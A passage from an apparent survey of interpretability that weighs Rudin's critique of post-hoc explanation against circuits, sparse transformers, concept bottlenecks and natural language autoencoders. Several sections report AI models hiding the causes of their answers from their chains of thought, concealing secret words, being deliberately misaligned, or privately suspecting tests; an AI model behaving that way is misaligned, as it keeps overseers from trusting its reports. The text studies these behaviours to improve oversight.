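In Lipton's terms, a circuit concerns transparency, even though researchers find it after training. He allows for this overlap, writing that his division "is not absolute". Some techniques that people call post-hoc try to establish what a model's parameters do, an aim he counts under transparency. His division is more informative about circuits than Molnar's, because it separates them from methods that only summarise predictions.

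### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc methods. Its argument concerns decisions such as bail and parole.

1. An explanation is a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour.
2. If the explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box.
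3. The black box would then be interpretable, and nobody would need two models.
4. But the black box is too complicated for people to understand, so an explanation they can understand must differ from it and be wrong for some inputs.
5. People who don't know where the explanation is wrong cannot trust it, and so cannot use it as a reason to trust the black box.

If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases. Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start, arguing that for tables with meaningful columns, such models usually predict about as well as complicated ones. COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, requires more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, three simple rules based on age and past crimes are equally accurate.

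COMPAS also illustrates how an explanation can match a model's predictions closely without reflecting how the model makes them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

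Rudin does not always distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. She writes that explanations cannot have perfect "fidelity", but argues for this from what would follow if they were completely "faithful". If "faithful" here means matching the model's outputs, the formula n(n + 1)/2 is a counterexample, since it gives the same results as a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, but is a simpler procedure. Rudin could answer that people should then use the formula and discard the program, which is what she recommends for black boxes.

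If the second step is about the process, it holds only for complete descriptions. The statement that a certain attention head in GPT-2 copies the token it attends to can be true without being equal to the model, even though it leaves out nearly everything else the model does.

### Does the argument apply to circuits?

Researchers disagree on whether mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts it with "post-hoc correlations", and Barez and colleagues discuss probing and other "post-hoc analyses" separately from mechanistic methods. But *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classifies sparse autoencoders and causal interventions as post-hoc, and Zhao and colleagues classified mechanistic interpretability in general the same way. The disagreement is largely about terminology, since some writers use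 "post-hoc" for analysis after training, while others use it for analysis that establishes only correlations.

Rudin's first step does not describe the claims mechanistic interpretability researchers want to make. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable and to describe what inside the model causes its behaviour. A claim about two attention heads can meet this standard without predicting the model's output on every text.

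In practice, however, researchers reach many of these claims through separate models, and the argument applies directly to those models. Sparse autoencoders and replacement models both reproduce the original imperfectly. Error nodes make a replacement model's outputs match the original's, but nobody has explained what the error nodes contain. Researchers typically test a circuit of attention heads by mean-ablating all the other heads, which also produces a simplified model that only roughly matches the original.

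Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare a replacement model to a laboratory animal that biologists study in place of another species. They argue that matching outputs cannot show that a transcoder's units correspond to anything in the original model. Interventions such as swapping "Texas" for "California" units provide better evidence, because they changed Claude's own answer, whereas a misleading substitute would often predict effects that never appear. But the units still belong to the transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld consider the problem "reduced and not removed".

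That seems right for attribution graphs. Claims that researchers read from the model's own weights, such as the account of an induction head, avoid the problem because they involve no substitute. But they still face another of Rudin's objections, that an accurate explanation can leave out too much to be useful. In her example, the saliency maps of one photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image the network used, but not why it favored one label over the other. The graph that traced Claude's answer to the letter "B" has a similar gap, because it didn't show how Claude knew that 1945 was correct.

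Rudin's advice is also harder to apply to language. Three rules can replace COMPAS, but no short list of rules can continue an arbitrary text or write a computer program. Researchers who want to follow her advice have to change the transformer itself.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations. A neuron with few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations, and the model has less room to spread one concept over many neurons.

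To measure how readable the result was, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one task, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than attention heads and include single neurons and single residual stream channels. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

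The circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same training loss. Removing only a circuit from the network severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
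2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, it therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal that marks opening brackets over the text so far. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the signal is 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the model treats a list as nested if the average exceeds 0.15. If there are two opening brackets in the first 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. If the list runs to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and the model closes only one.

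Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. This confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because it concerned inputs that they had not used to find the circuit. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both their ability and their interpretability. But the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

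They also tried to study existing dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on the colon after "while True" in Python. But a bridged sparse model is a substitute for the model that people actually use, so Rudin's argument applies again.

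Sparse transformers, studied in their own right, fall on both sides of the distinction. Their learning algorithm restricts the search to sparse models. Molnar requires a restricted search of models that are interpretable by design, but sparse models are not automatically readable. The researchers still had to choose a task, prune the model, remove leftover nodes by hand and test their descriptions with activation patching, whereas the temperature weight in the bike regression can be read directly. Analyzing each of the three circuits they examined closely took about a day of a researcher's work.

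The researchers hope that people will eventually find circuits without choosing a task first. The main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. The channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers expect it would be difficult to trace without data from the task.

### Can people read single weights?

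A sparse transformer would be closer to a regression if each of its weights had a meaning on its own. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this on feed-forward weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026). They set one weight to zero and found the places in a collection of texts where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions describing what those places had in common.

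To score a description, they restored the weight only where the description applies, and then only where it does not. Let L be the model's normal loss, L₀ its loss without the weight, L₊ its loss with the weight restored only where the description applies, and L₋ its loss with the weight restored only elsewhere:

recovery = 1 − (L₊ − L) / (L₀ − L)

inverse = 1 − (L₋ − L) / (L₀ − L)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

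Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, while restoring it elsewhere lowers it only to 2.008. Recovery is then 0.9, inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8, above the required 0.75. A description that applied everywhere would score 1, so the researchers also rejected any description that covered more than half of all positions.

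| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All percentages are of nonzero weights. The two story models give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and a training collection. The sparse one has about six times as many reliably interpretable weights. Descriptions that nobody has checked on new text can be misleading, as the first column shows. In Pythia, 12% of the weights passed on the original text, but almost none passed reliably.

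Dense models may still be interpretable despite their low rates, because under superposition there is no reason to expect a single weight to have a separate role. The more important limit is that at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the strictest test. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters. For one weight, this is near words such as "called" and "shouted", but what it contributes there is left unexplained.

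### Concept bottlenecks and other designs

Weight sparsity is one of many ways to make a language model more readable. In an April 2026 survey, Gao, Meng and colleagues group these designs under five principles.

| Principle | Idea | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Use operations with a clear mathematical meaning | Models that add up one curve per input feature |
| Concept alignment | Make internal variables stand for named concepts | Concept-bottleneck models |
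| Representational decomposability | Keep different factors in separate parts of the representation | Backpack language models |
| Explicit modularisation | Send each input through selected modules | Mixture-of-experts models |
| Latent sparsity induction | Train the network to suppress unneeded connections or activations | Gated linear units |

Gao, Meng and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the "critical computation path", so that changing them directly changes the output. This definition excludes sparse autoencoders, whose units the model never uses, but it doesn't clearly exclude circuits in ordinary transformers. An attention head in GPT-2 lies on the path, and changing it can change the output, so a head that researchers understand seems to satisfy the criterion. Yet their survey classifies causal interventions on such components as post-hoc.

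A concept-bottleneck model first predicts human-chosen concepts and then calculates its answer from them. For instance, a model that rates restaurant reviews might first score the food, the service and the price. In the strict version, the answer depends only on these concepts. Such models often lose accuracy because the list leaves out information the task requires.

The survey describes CB-LLM, by Sun and colleagues (2025), which extends the concept bottleneck to language models. It adds a second, unlabelled pathway so that the model can use information outside the chosen concepts. Adversarial training is meant to keep the concepts out of this pathway by penalising it for carrying information that could identify them. People can read the concept scores, but not everything else that influences the generated text. The bottleneck also does not explain how the network calculates each concept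 score from the input text.

Backpack language models give every word in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, which can correspond to its different senses, and predict the next token from a weighted sum of these vectors. The sum is exact, unlike a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. But the weights depend on the entire text, and the sense vectors do not explain why the weights have the values they do.

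Rudin's interpretable models range from fully transparent ones to ones whose form is only lightly constrained. Most of these language models belong towards the lightly constrained end, so calling them "intrinsic" is reasonable as long as students don't take the word to mean that no further analysis is needed.

### Chains of thought

Verbal explanations are a second hard case. Lipton treats them as post-hoc. In his main example, one model chooses actions and another describes the strategy. Because the second model was trained on explanations by human players, it may produce plausible text that does not match how the first model chooses actions.

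A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. It differs from Lipton's example because the same model writes both the text and the answer. The text can also affect the answer, because the model reads it before answering. It is therefore not post-hoc in the sense of coming after inference. By the criterion of Gao, Meng and colleagues, it would be intrinsic whenever changing it changes the answer.

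Šekrst and Geld summarise experiments in which a model's chain of thought often did not reflect how it reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, and the models often still gave the same answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models acted on misleading hints in the prompt without mentioning them in their chains of thought.

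The experiments with hints are the stronger evidence against chains of thought as explanations. If an answer stays the same when researchers cut part of the text, it didn't depend on that part, but the text could still describe a computation that the model also carried out internally. When an unmentioned hint changes the answer, the chain has left out a cause. These results come from models of 2023 to 2025, and the rates may differ for newer ones. Šekrst and Geld also advise caution whatever the rates, because training rewards a chain for leading to the right answer and does not check whether it describes the process.

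*Pando* (2026) tests what models say about themselves under more controlled conditions, though it does not focus on chains of thought. Its models make decisions by a known rule. The researchers trained some to state the true rule, some to give no explanation and some to confidently state a false rule. When the explanations were true, asking the model predicted its behaviour at least as well as any method with access to its internals. Access to internals helped only if the method isolated the internal features that mattered for the decision. A verbal explanation can therefore be the best one available, but someone examining an ordinary model does not know in advance whether its explanations are true.

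### Descriptions of activations

A different approach uses a second model to put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic. A "verbalizer" V receives an activation vector h and writes a short description. A "reconstructor" R reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

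‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Both parts start as copies of the language model under study. Without initial training, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. At this stage the reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. The method is post-hoc in both of Søgaard's senses, because researchers train the verbalizer after training the model, and it describes an activation after the model has computed it.

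In one case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was probably Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

The researchers also tested some descriptions by intervening on the model. In one case, the description of the model's activations at the end of a couplet's first line included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and reconstructed a vector from each version. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

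Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. They attribute the readable style to the initial training and to a penalty for drifting away from it. The descriptions also include invented details. For example, if a text mentions a dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and check them by other means.

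Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem goes beyond occasional errors, because a description that merely identifies an activation is enough to reconstruct it. The phrases "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first indicates how the model arrived at it. If both phrases led to the same vector, they would receive the same score. A false account of what the activation does would also receive that score if its wording led to the same vector.

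Evidence from the method's developers partly supports this. Deleting a true claim about the input text from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, however, deleting one related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if the score rewarded closeness to the subject. The rate of invented claims also stayed flat during training. These tests covered only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

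Chalnev independently developed a similar method and obtained comparable results. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev interpreted the high figure as mostly confirming that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, but it uses "faithfulness" to mean only that a claim is true of the activation, not that the claim describes what the model computes from that activation.

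A more basic objection is that the verbalizer might ignore most of the activation and guess at the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against this from 12 models that had learned to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). It applied verbalizers trained on the original models, unchanged, to the concealing models' activations on prompts that did not contain the words. The descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that describing the difference between a concealing model's activations and the original model's revealed the word for most models tested. The descriptions can therefore contain information that is in the activations but not in the text, although this does not establish how the model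 uses it.

Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. This suspicion appears in their descriptions more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after they make the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal feature for artificial wording or benchmark format would change in the same way. Models with planted secrets or goals make checking easier, because researchers know the right answer. In one such model, which its creators had deliberately misaligned, automated investigators found the cause of the misalignment more often when they had these descriptions. For a model in ordinary use, researchers could trace the Russian replies to faulty training data, but they have no comparable record of whether the model believed it was being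 tested.

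## What it means to explain a model

Natural language autoencoders produce descriptions that are easy to read and often identify the right activation. Whether these descriptions explain anything depends on what people want from an explanation. Textbooks mostly start from the person receiving the explanation, while mechanistic researchers start from the process that produced the output.

### Explanations for people

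Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from the social sciences on how people explain things. He drew four conclusions for researchers who want AI systems to explain their decisions:

- People want contrastive explanations. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unstated. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil.
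- People select. They expect one or two causes, not the complete list.
- Explanations are social, because the explainer fits them to what the listener already seems to believe.
- Causes satisfy people better than probabilities do.

The foil can change which answer is good. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" works if they expected her to leave it closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that choice equally well.

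A foil also makes the explainer's job easier. Suppose a manager asks why the bike regression predicts fewer rentals for Saturday than for Friday, and the two days are otherwise identical. The complete answer is that Saturday is not a working day, which lowers the prediction by 124.9 bikes. The explainer can leave out temperature and season because they affect both predictions equally.

Molnar adopts much of this. In *Interpretability*, a page from an earlier edition, he borrows Miller's definition of interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. He reserves "explanation" for individual predictions. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, also from an earlier edition, he advises giving one to three reasons and favouring unusual ones. An expensive house's two balconies may explain its price better than its size does, even if size contributes just as much.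 He also observes, with some discomfort, that people care less about an explanation's fidelity than about whether it is selective, contrastive and suited to its audience.

Both writers limit the scope of this advice. Miller is mainly concerned with everyday explanations of particular events and only partly with the general relationships that scientists study. Molnar tells readers to ignore the advice when they debug a model or the law requires them to list every influence, because they then need what he calls a complete causal attribution. Mechanistic researchers are usually in a similar position, so Molnar's exception covers most of their work.

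Miller, however, distinguishes finding the causes of an event from explaining it to someone, and argues that showing a causal chain only does the first. By this standard, an attribution graph becomes an explanation only when somebody can use it to understand the model's answer.

Miller also reports that Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a foil. Sometimes people are curious how something came about, and a good answer then traces an uninterrupted chain of causes. Tracing such a chain is close to what philosophers of science mean by describing a mechanism.

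### Parts, activities and interventions

The best-known definition of mechanisms, from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), is "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that cross a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical charge. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing and binding are activities. The organisation includes where the entities are and the order in which they act.

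A complete description of a mechanism covers every step. If A leads to B and B leads to C, someone who cannot say how B leads to C has not fully explained C. The attribution graph for the prompt about Aunt Sally has this kind of gap because it does not show why the model attends to the earlier "Sally".

An explanation must also describe what the entities do, not just name them. Machamer and colleagues argue that what penicillin does, rather than penicillin itself, cures pneumonia. An ablation study that ranks attention heads by importance identifies which heads matter but not what they do.

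They based their account on molecular biology and neurobiology and left open how far it extends beyond those fields. In a transformer, every activity is ultimately arithmetic. When researchers describe a head as "copying" a name, they are interpreting a series of multiplications, and that interpretation needs evidence of its own.

Much of this evidence comes from interventions. According to the philosopher James Woodward (2003), C is roughly a cause of E if some intervention on C would change E, provided the intervention does not affect E by a route that bypasses C. (Miller's one-sentence summary is stricter, since it seems to require that intervening on C could bring about any change in E.) Zero ablation can violate the condition against bypassing C, because it also removes a head's constant contribution.

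Woodward's test doesn't require access to a model's internals. Replacing "France" with "Italy" in a prompt is an intervention, and it can show that the word "France" causes the answer "Paris". A ceteris paribus plot also passes the test, because it shows how the bike prediction would change if the temperature changed. A mechanistic explanation has to pass the test at every causal step between the input and the output.

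### Why "Mary" and not "John"?

GPT-2 small continues the earlier prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with "Mary". Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John" (an invented number). Why did the model write "Mary" and not "John"?

An explanation in Miller's style could be: "Because John gave the drink. If Mary had given it, the model would have written 'John'." An analyst could check this by replacing the second "John" with "Mary" and seeing whether the difference falls to about −3. The explanation gives one cause, addresses the foil, and requires no technical knowledge, but it describes only how the output depends on the input.

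A mechanistic explanation would use the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. In this circuit, a signal about the repeated "John" makes later heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name. A researcher could test this by running the model on a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, saving the output of the heads that carry the signal, and patching it into the original run. The later heads should then attend less to "Mary", and the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits should fall.

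The mechanistic explanation is contrastive too. Leaving aside normalisation, the difference between the logits is a sum over the model's components:

logit("Mary") − logit("John") = sum of (contribution to "Mary" − contribution to "John")

A component that adds 2 to both logits, perhaps because a name fits at this point, doesn't change the difference between them. The circuit therefore does not explain why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "her". The circuit is also selective, because it leaves out most of the model's heads. So contrast and selection can't distinguish the textbook notion of explanation from the mechanistic one.

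Levels of description separate them better. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for a machine that processes information.

| Marr's level | Question | Answer for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the machine compute, and why is that appropriate? | The name of the recipient, who is usually the person not yet named as the giver |
| Algorithmic | Which steps and representations does it use? | It detects the repeated name, reduces attention to it and copies the other one |
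| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Matrix multiplications with GPT-2's weights, on a processor |

The explanation in Miller's style is evidence for an answer at the computational level, while the circuit is an answer at the algorithmic level. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers already know essentially everything about a network at the implementation level, because they have every weight and can repeat any calculation exactly. Biologists who study the brain have far less complete data about its parts. But knowing the implementation does not tell researchers which algorithm the network runs.

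### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it produces. They set four conditions, and each excludes something that people call an explanation.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, which returns probabilities for the next token. It leaves out the larger system, which may include a program that picks tokens, a chain of thought or external tools. If GPT-2 gives "John" a probability of 5% and the program happens to pick it, the network's internals explain the 5% but not the choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this is a serious limitation, because people interact with systems. The limitation matters most when a system runs a model many times or combines several models.

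An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the model, while an epistemic explanation may use fictions that help people predict or understand it. LIME's word weights are epistemic because they belong to a surrogate model.

A causal-mechanistic explanation traces a continuous chain of causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with three other kinds of explanation. A statistical explanation might relate ice cream sales to temperature, a telic one might explain the heart by its purpose of pumping blood, and a nomological one might derive the structure of a language from general laws of grammar.

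A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. For instance, the account of the "Mary" circuit predicts that blocking the heads that suppress "John" will raise John's logit relative to Mary's.

The conditions separate cases that the textbook taxonomy groups together. The gradient of a logit with respect to a token's embedding is model-level, falsifiable and arguably ontic, but it is a single slope, not a chain of causes. An attribution graph describes such a chain, with gaps where researchers froze the attention patterns. Its nodes are units of a transcoder, so it is ontic only if those units correspond to something in the original model.

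Requiring a continuous chain resembles the strict rule that, as Saphra and Wiegreffe noted, would exclude most of the field's early work. The conditions therefore work better as a description of what the field aims for. The ban on telic explanations is also hard to reconcile with Marr's computational level, which specifies the goal of a computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations at both that level and the algorithmic one. They could answer that a goal may help to describe a mechanism but cannot replace the mechanism.

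### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. It has "behavioural faithfulness" if it produces the same outputs as the model, which this report calls fidelity. It has "explanatory faithfulness" if its intermediate steps also match the model's. They define explanatory faithfulness over a particular distribution of inputs. If the explanation implies activations s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on at successive layers, and the model's activations are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, then each s should be close to the corresponding x.

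Two explanations of the "Mary" example show the difference. In the first, the model follows the circuit's steps, and in the second, it counts how often each name occurs and copies the least frequent one. Both predict "Mary" here and the right name in every similar sentence with two people. But only the first implies that a signal against "John" reaches the last position before any head copies a name. A researcher can look for that signal and intervene on it.

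A second copy of GPT-2 would meet this definition because it matches every activation exactly, yet it would explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem by also requiring an explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. A zip file would not meet this requirement because it is shorter than the original data but no easier to understand. The mechanistic account, too, therefore depends on whether the person receiving the explanation can understand it.

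Because "John is repeated" is an English statement and activations are vectors, a researcher applying the definition also has to decide which activations match the statement. An account of two attention heads doesn't cover most layers, so it can be true without being explanatorily faithful to the model as a whole.

Even a method that meets all four conditions may not lead to a single explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with a case, noticed by Wu and colleagues (2024), in which two research teams published apparently valid but inconsistent mechanistic explanations of the same model. The paper therefore proposes further criteria for choosing between explanations, including simplicity and success on data not used to devise the explanation.

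Another of their criteria is that an explanation should be hard to vary. They score an explanation E by how well it fits the data, minus its complexity k:

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

E is hard to vary if every small edit lowers this score. Suppose the account of the "Mary" circuit doesn't fit one sentence, so a researcher adds "except when the giver is called Ann". If the exception raises the first term by 1 and the complexity by 3, the score falls by 2, and the researcher should leave it out. The result depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that different measures can rank explanations differently.

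### The case against divide-and-conquer

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, criticise how the wider field of explainable AI works. Researchers there develop many separate methods, identify situations in which someone needs an explanation, and match a method to each. Kästner and Crook call this a divide-and-conquer strategy. They accept that it often succeeds. LIME helps people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations tell rejected applicants what they would have to change. But they argue that it cannot meet some of society's demands:

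1. Each method returns one kind of information about a model, and the results of different methods often remain unconnected.
2. Such results do not show how the model's parts work together.
3. People need to know how the parts work together to anticipate what the model will do in unfamiliar situations.
4. Safety depends on anticipating this, because nobody can test every input.
5. Safety therefore requires mechanistic research as well.

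CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A saliency map could have highlighted the label, but it would not have shown why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain.

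Kästner and Crook's positive example is a curve-detecting circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five layers and contains about 50,000 parameters. The researchers generated images that strongly activated individual neurons, grouped the neurons by what they responded to, and followed the connections back towards the input. To check that the neurons weren't only recognising certain curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow the same algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original did.

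Rebuilding a mechanism from its description is a demanding test, and the curve circuit passes it. The case for "holistic" explanation, an account of a model's entire functional structure, is weaker. The circuit covers only one kind of shape in the early layers of a single network, and attribution graphs of language models give satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts. The CLIP example doesn't prove that internal access was necessary, since a tester who thought of sticking labels on objects would also have found the mistake. Knowledge of the neurons helps because it suggests which tests to run.

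Kästner and Crook answer several practical objections. Large models have too many parameters to examine one by one, but researchers can look for recurring patterns. A function that does not map onto single neurons or layers may still map onto a distributed structure. If people lack concepts for what a model represents, scientists can invent new ones, as they regularly do. The work is slow and expensive, although findings about one model may carry over to others. Kästner and Crook present these replies as reasons to attempt the research. They call mechanistic and traditional methods complementary and do not claim that every user needs mechanistic ones.

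Two of their points bear on the textbook taxonomy. They distinguish "holistic" from "global", noting that Molnar classifies partial dependence plots as global even though such a plot shows only how the average prediction changes with an input feature. They also hold that mechanistic research differs from the rest of the field in how it coordinates methods, not in the methods it uses. A saliency map, for example, could be one step in a mechanistic investigation. If they are right, a classification of individual methods cannot fully represent the difference.

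### Audience, purpose and idealisation

Many researchers would say that no explanation is best for everyone. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), like Miller, hold that people who ask why a model behaved as it did need contrastive, selective and interactive answers. In *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter new to the third edition, Molnar calls interpretability "a means to an end" and tells readers to choose methods by their goals. A circuit diagram might not help a developer who wants to improve a model, a regulator who wants evidence that a medical device is safe, or drought planners who want to know why a forecast of the water supply is unusually low.

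On this view, an explanation may also contain deliberate falsehoods. Physicists ignore friction when they explain a pendulum's swing, and people accept the explanation even though real pendulums slow down. Kästner and Crook themselves say that scientists normally use idealisation to make a subject understandable. Miller suggests giving AI systems a separate, possibly approximate model of their own decisions, used only to generate explanations. He recommends this even for decision trees, which textbooks regard as already interpretable.

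Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this, although it is in tension with their demand for ontic explanations. They grant that the best explanation depends on a person's existing concepts and goals. Someone who only wants to steer a model can tolerate a rougher account than someone who must guarantee its safety. They add that researchers always bring their own assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that internal features are sparse and linear.

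The two sides mainly disagree about how far this dependence extends. An audience's purpose can determine which question to answer, how much detail to give and how much error is acceptable, but not whether a particular claim is true. The frictionless pendulum is a useful model because physicists know what it leaves out and can estimate the effect. A user who receives a surrogate model's weights usually doesn't know what the surrogate leaves out or how much that matters, which was Rudin's complaint about explaining black boxes.

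Miller notes that if the goal is to make people trust a system, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better than a more likely one. Such an explanation suits the explainer's purpose, but it may not tell the listener why the system made its decision, which is what the listener wanted to know.

In the "Mary" example, "because John gave the drink" is a good answer for a casual user, and it is true but incomplete. It is misleading only if someone presents it as the procedure GPT-2 follows.

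### Does the taxonomy mislead?

If the same question has answers of such different kinds, students need to know which kind a method provides. Critics could charge that the textbook taxonomy hides this:

1. The taxonomy sorts methods by procedure.
2. Methods in the same category can support different kinds of claim. A gradient saliency map and an attribution graph are both post-hoc, local and model-specific, for example.
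3. Students infer the kind of claim from the category.
4. The taxonomy therefore misleads students.

The premise about procedure is only partly right, because "local" and "global" describe what a result covers, not how an analyst obtains it. But the argument only requires that none of the three distinctions separates results about a model's function from results about its process, which is true of Molnar's definitions.

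Two tiny networks show that methods with the same labels can support different claims. Both return 2x for any input x, but one passes x through a single hidden unit and doubles the result, while the other passes x through two hidden units and adds their outputs.

| | One hidden unit | Two hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Paths in the graph | One, contributing 6 | Two, contributing 3 each |
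| Output after removing a unit | 0 | 3 |

The graphs describe the process, so they differ even though the gradient, which describes the function, is the same. An analyst can calculate both the gradient and the graph for one input from the trained weights.

Molnar's third edition makes the problem slightly worse. It no longer has a category for methods that are post-hoc, local and model-specific, so saliency maps, learned features and attribution graphs all fall into one undivided model-specific category.

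Every classification ignores some differences, so grouping unlike things is not in itself a fault. Zoologists group bats with whales, which does no harm unless someone concludes that whales can fly. Whether the criticism holds therefore depends on how students use the categories.

Molnar could make two replies. The first is that the lines between his categories are blurred, as he warns in *Methods Overview*. But blurred lines only make some methods hard to classify. The saliency map and the attribution graph are easy to classify, and the problem is that they fall into the same category.

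Molnar could also reply that he offers only an overview, which isn't wrong just because it leaves things out, and that readers are responsible if they use it for something it wasn't meant for. This reply is better, and the chapter partly supports it. Molnar lists the question that each neural network method answers, and he warns that LIME and SHAP are themselves a kind of model on top of the original, which may make them unsuitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

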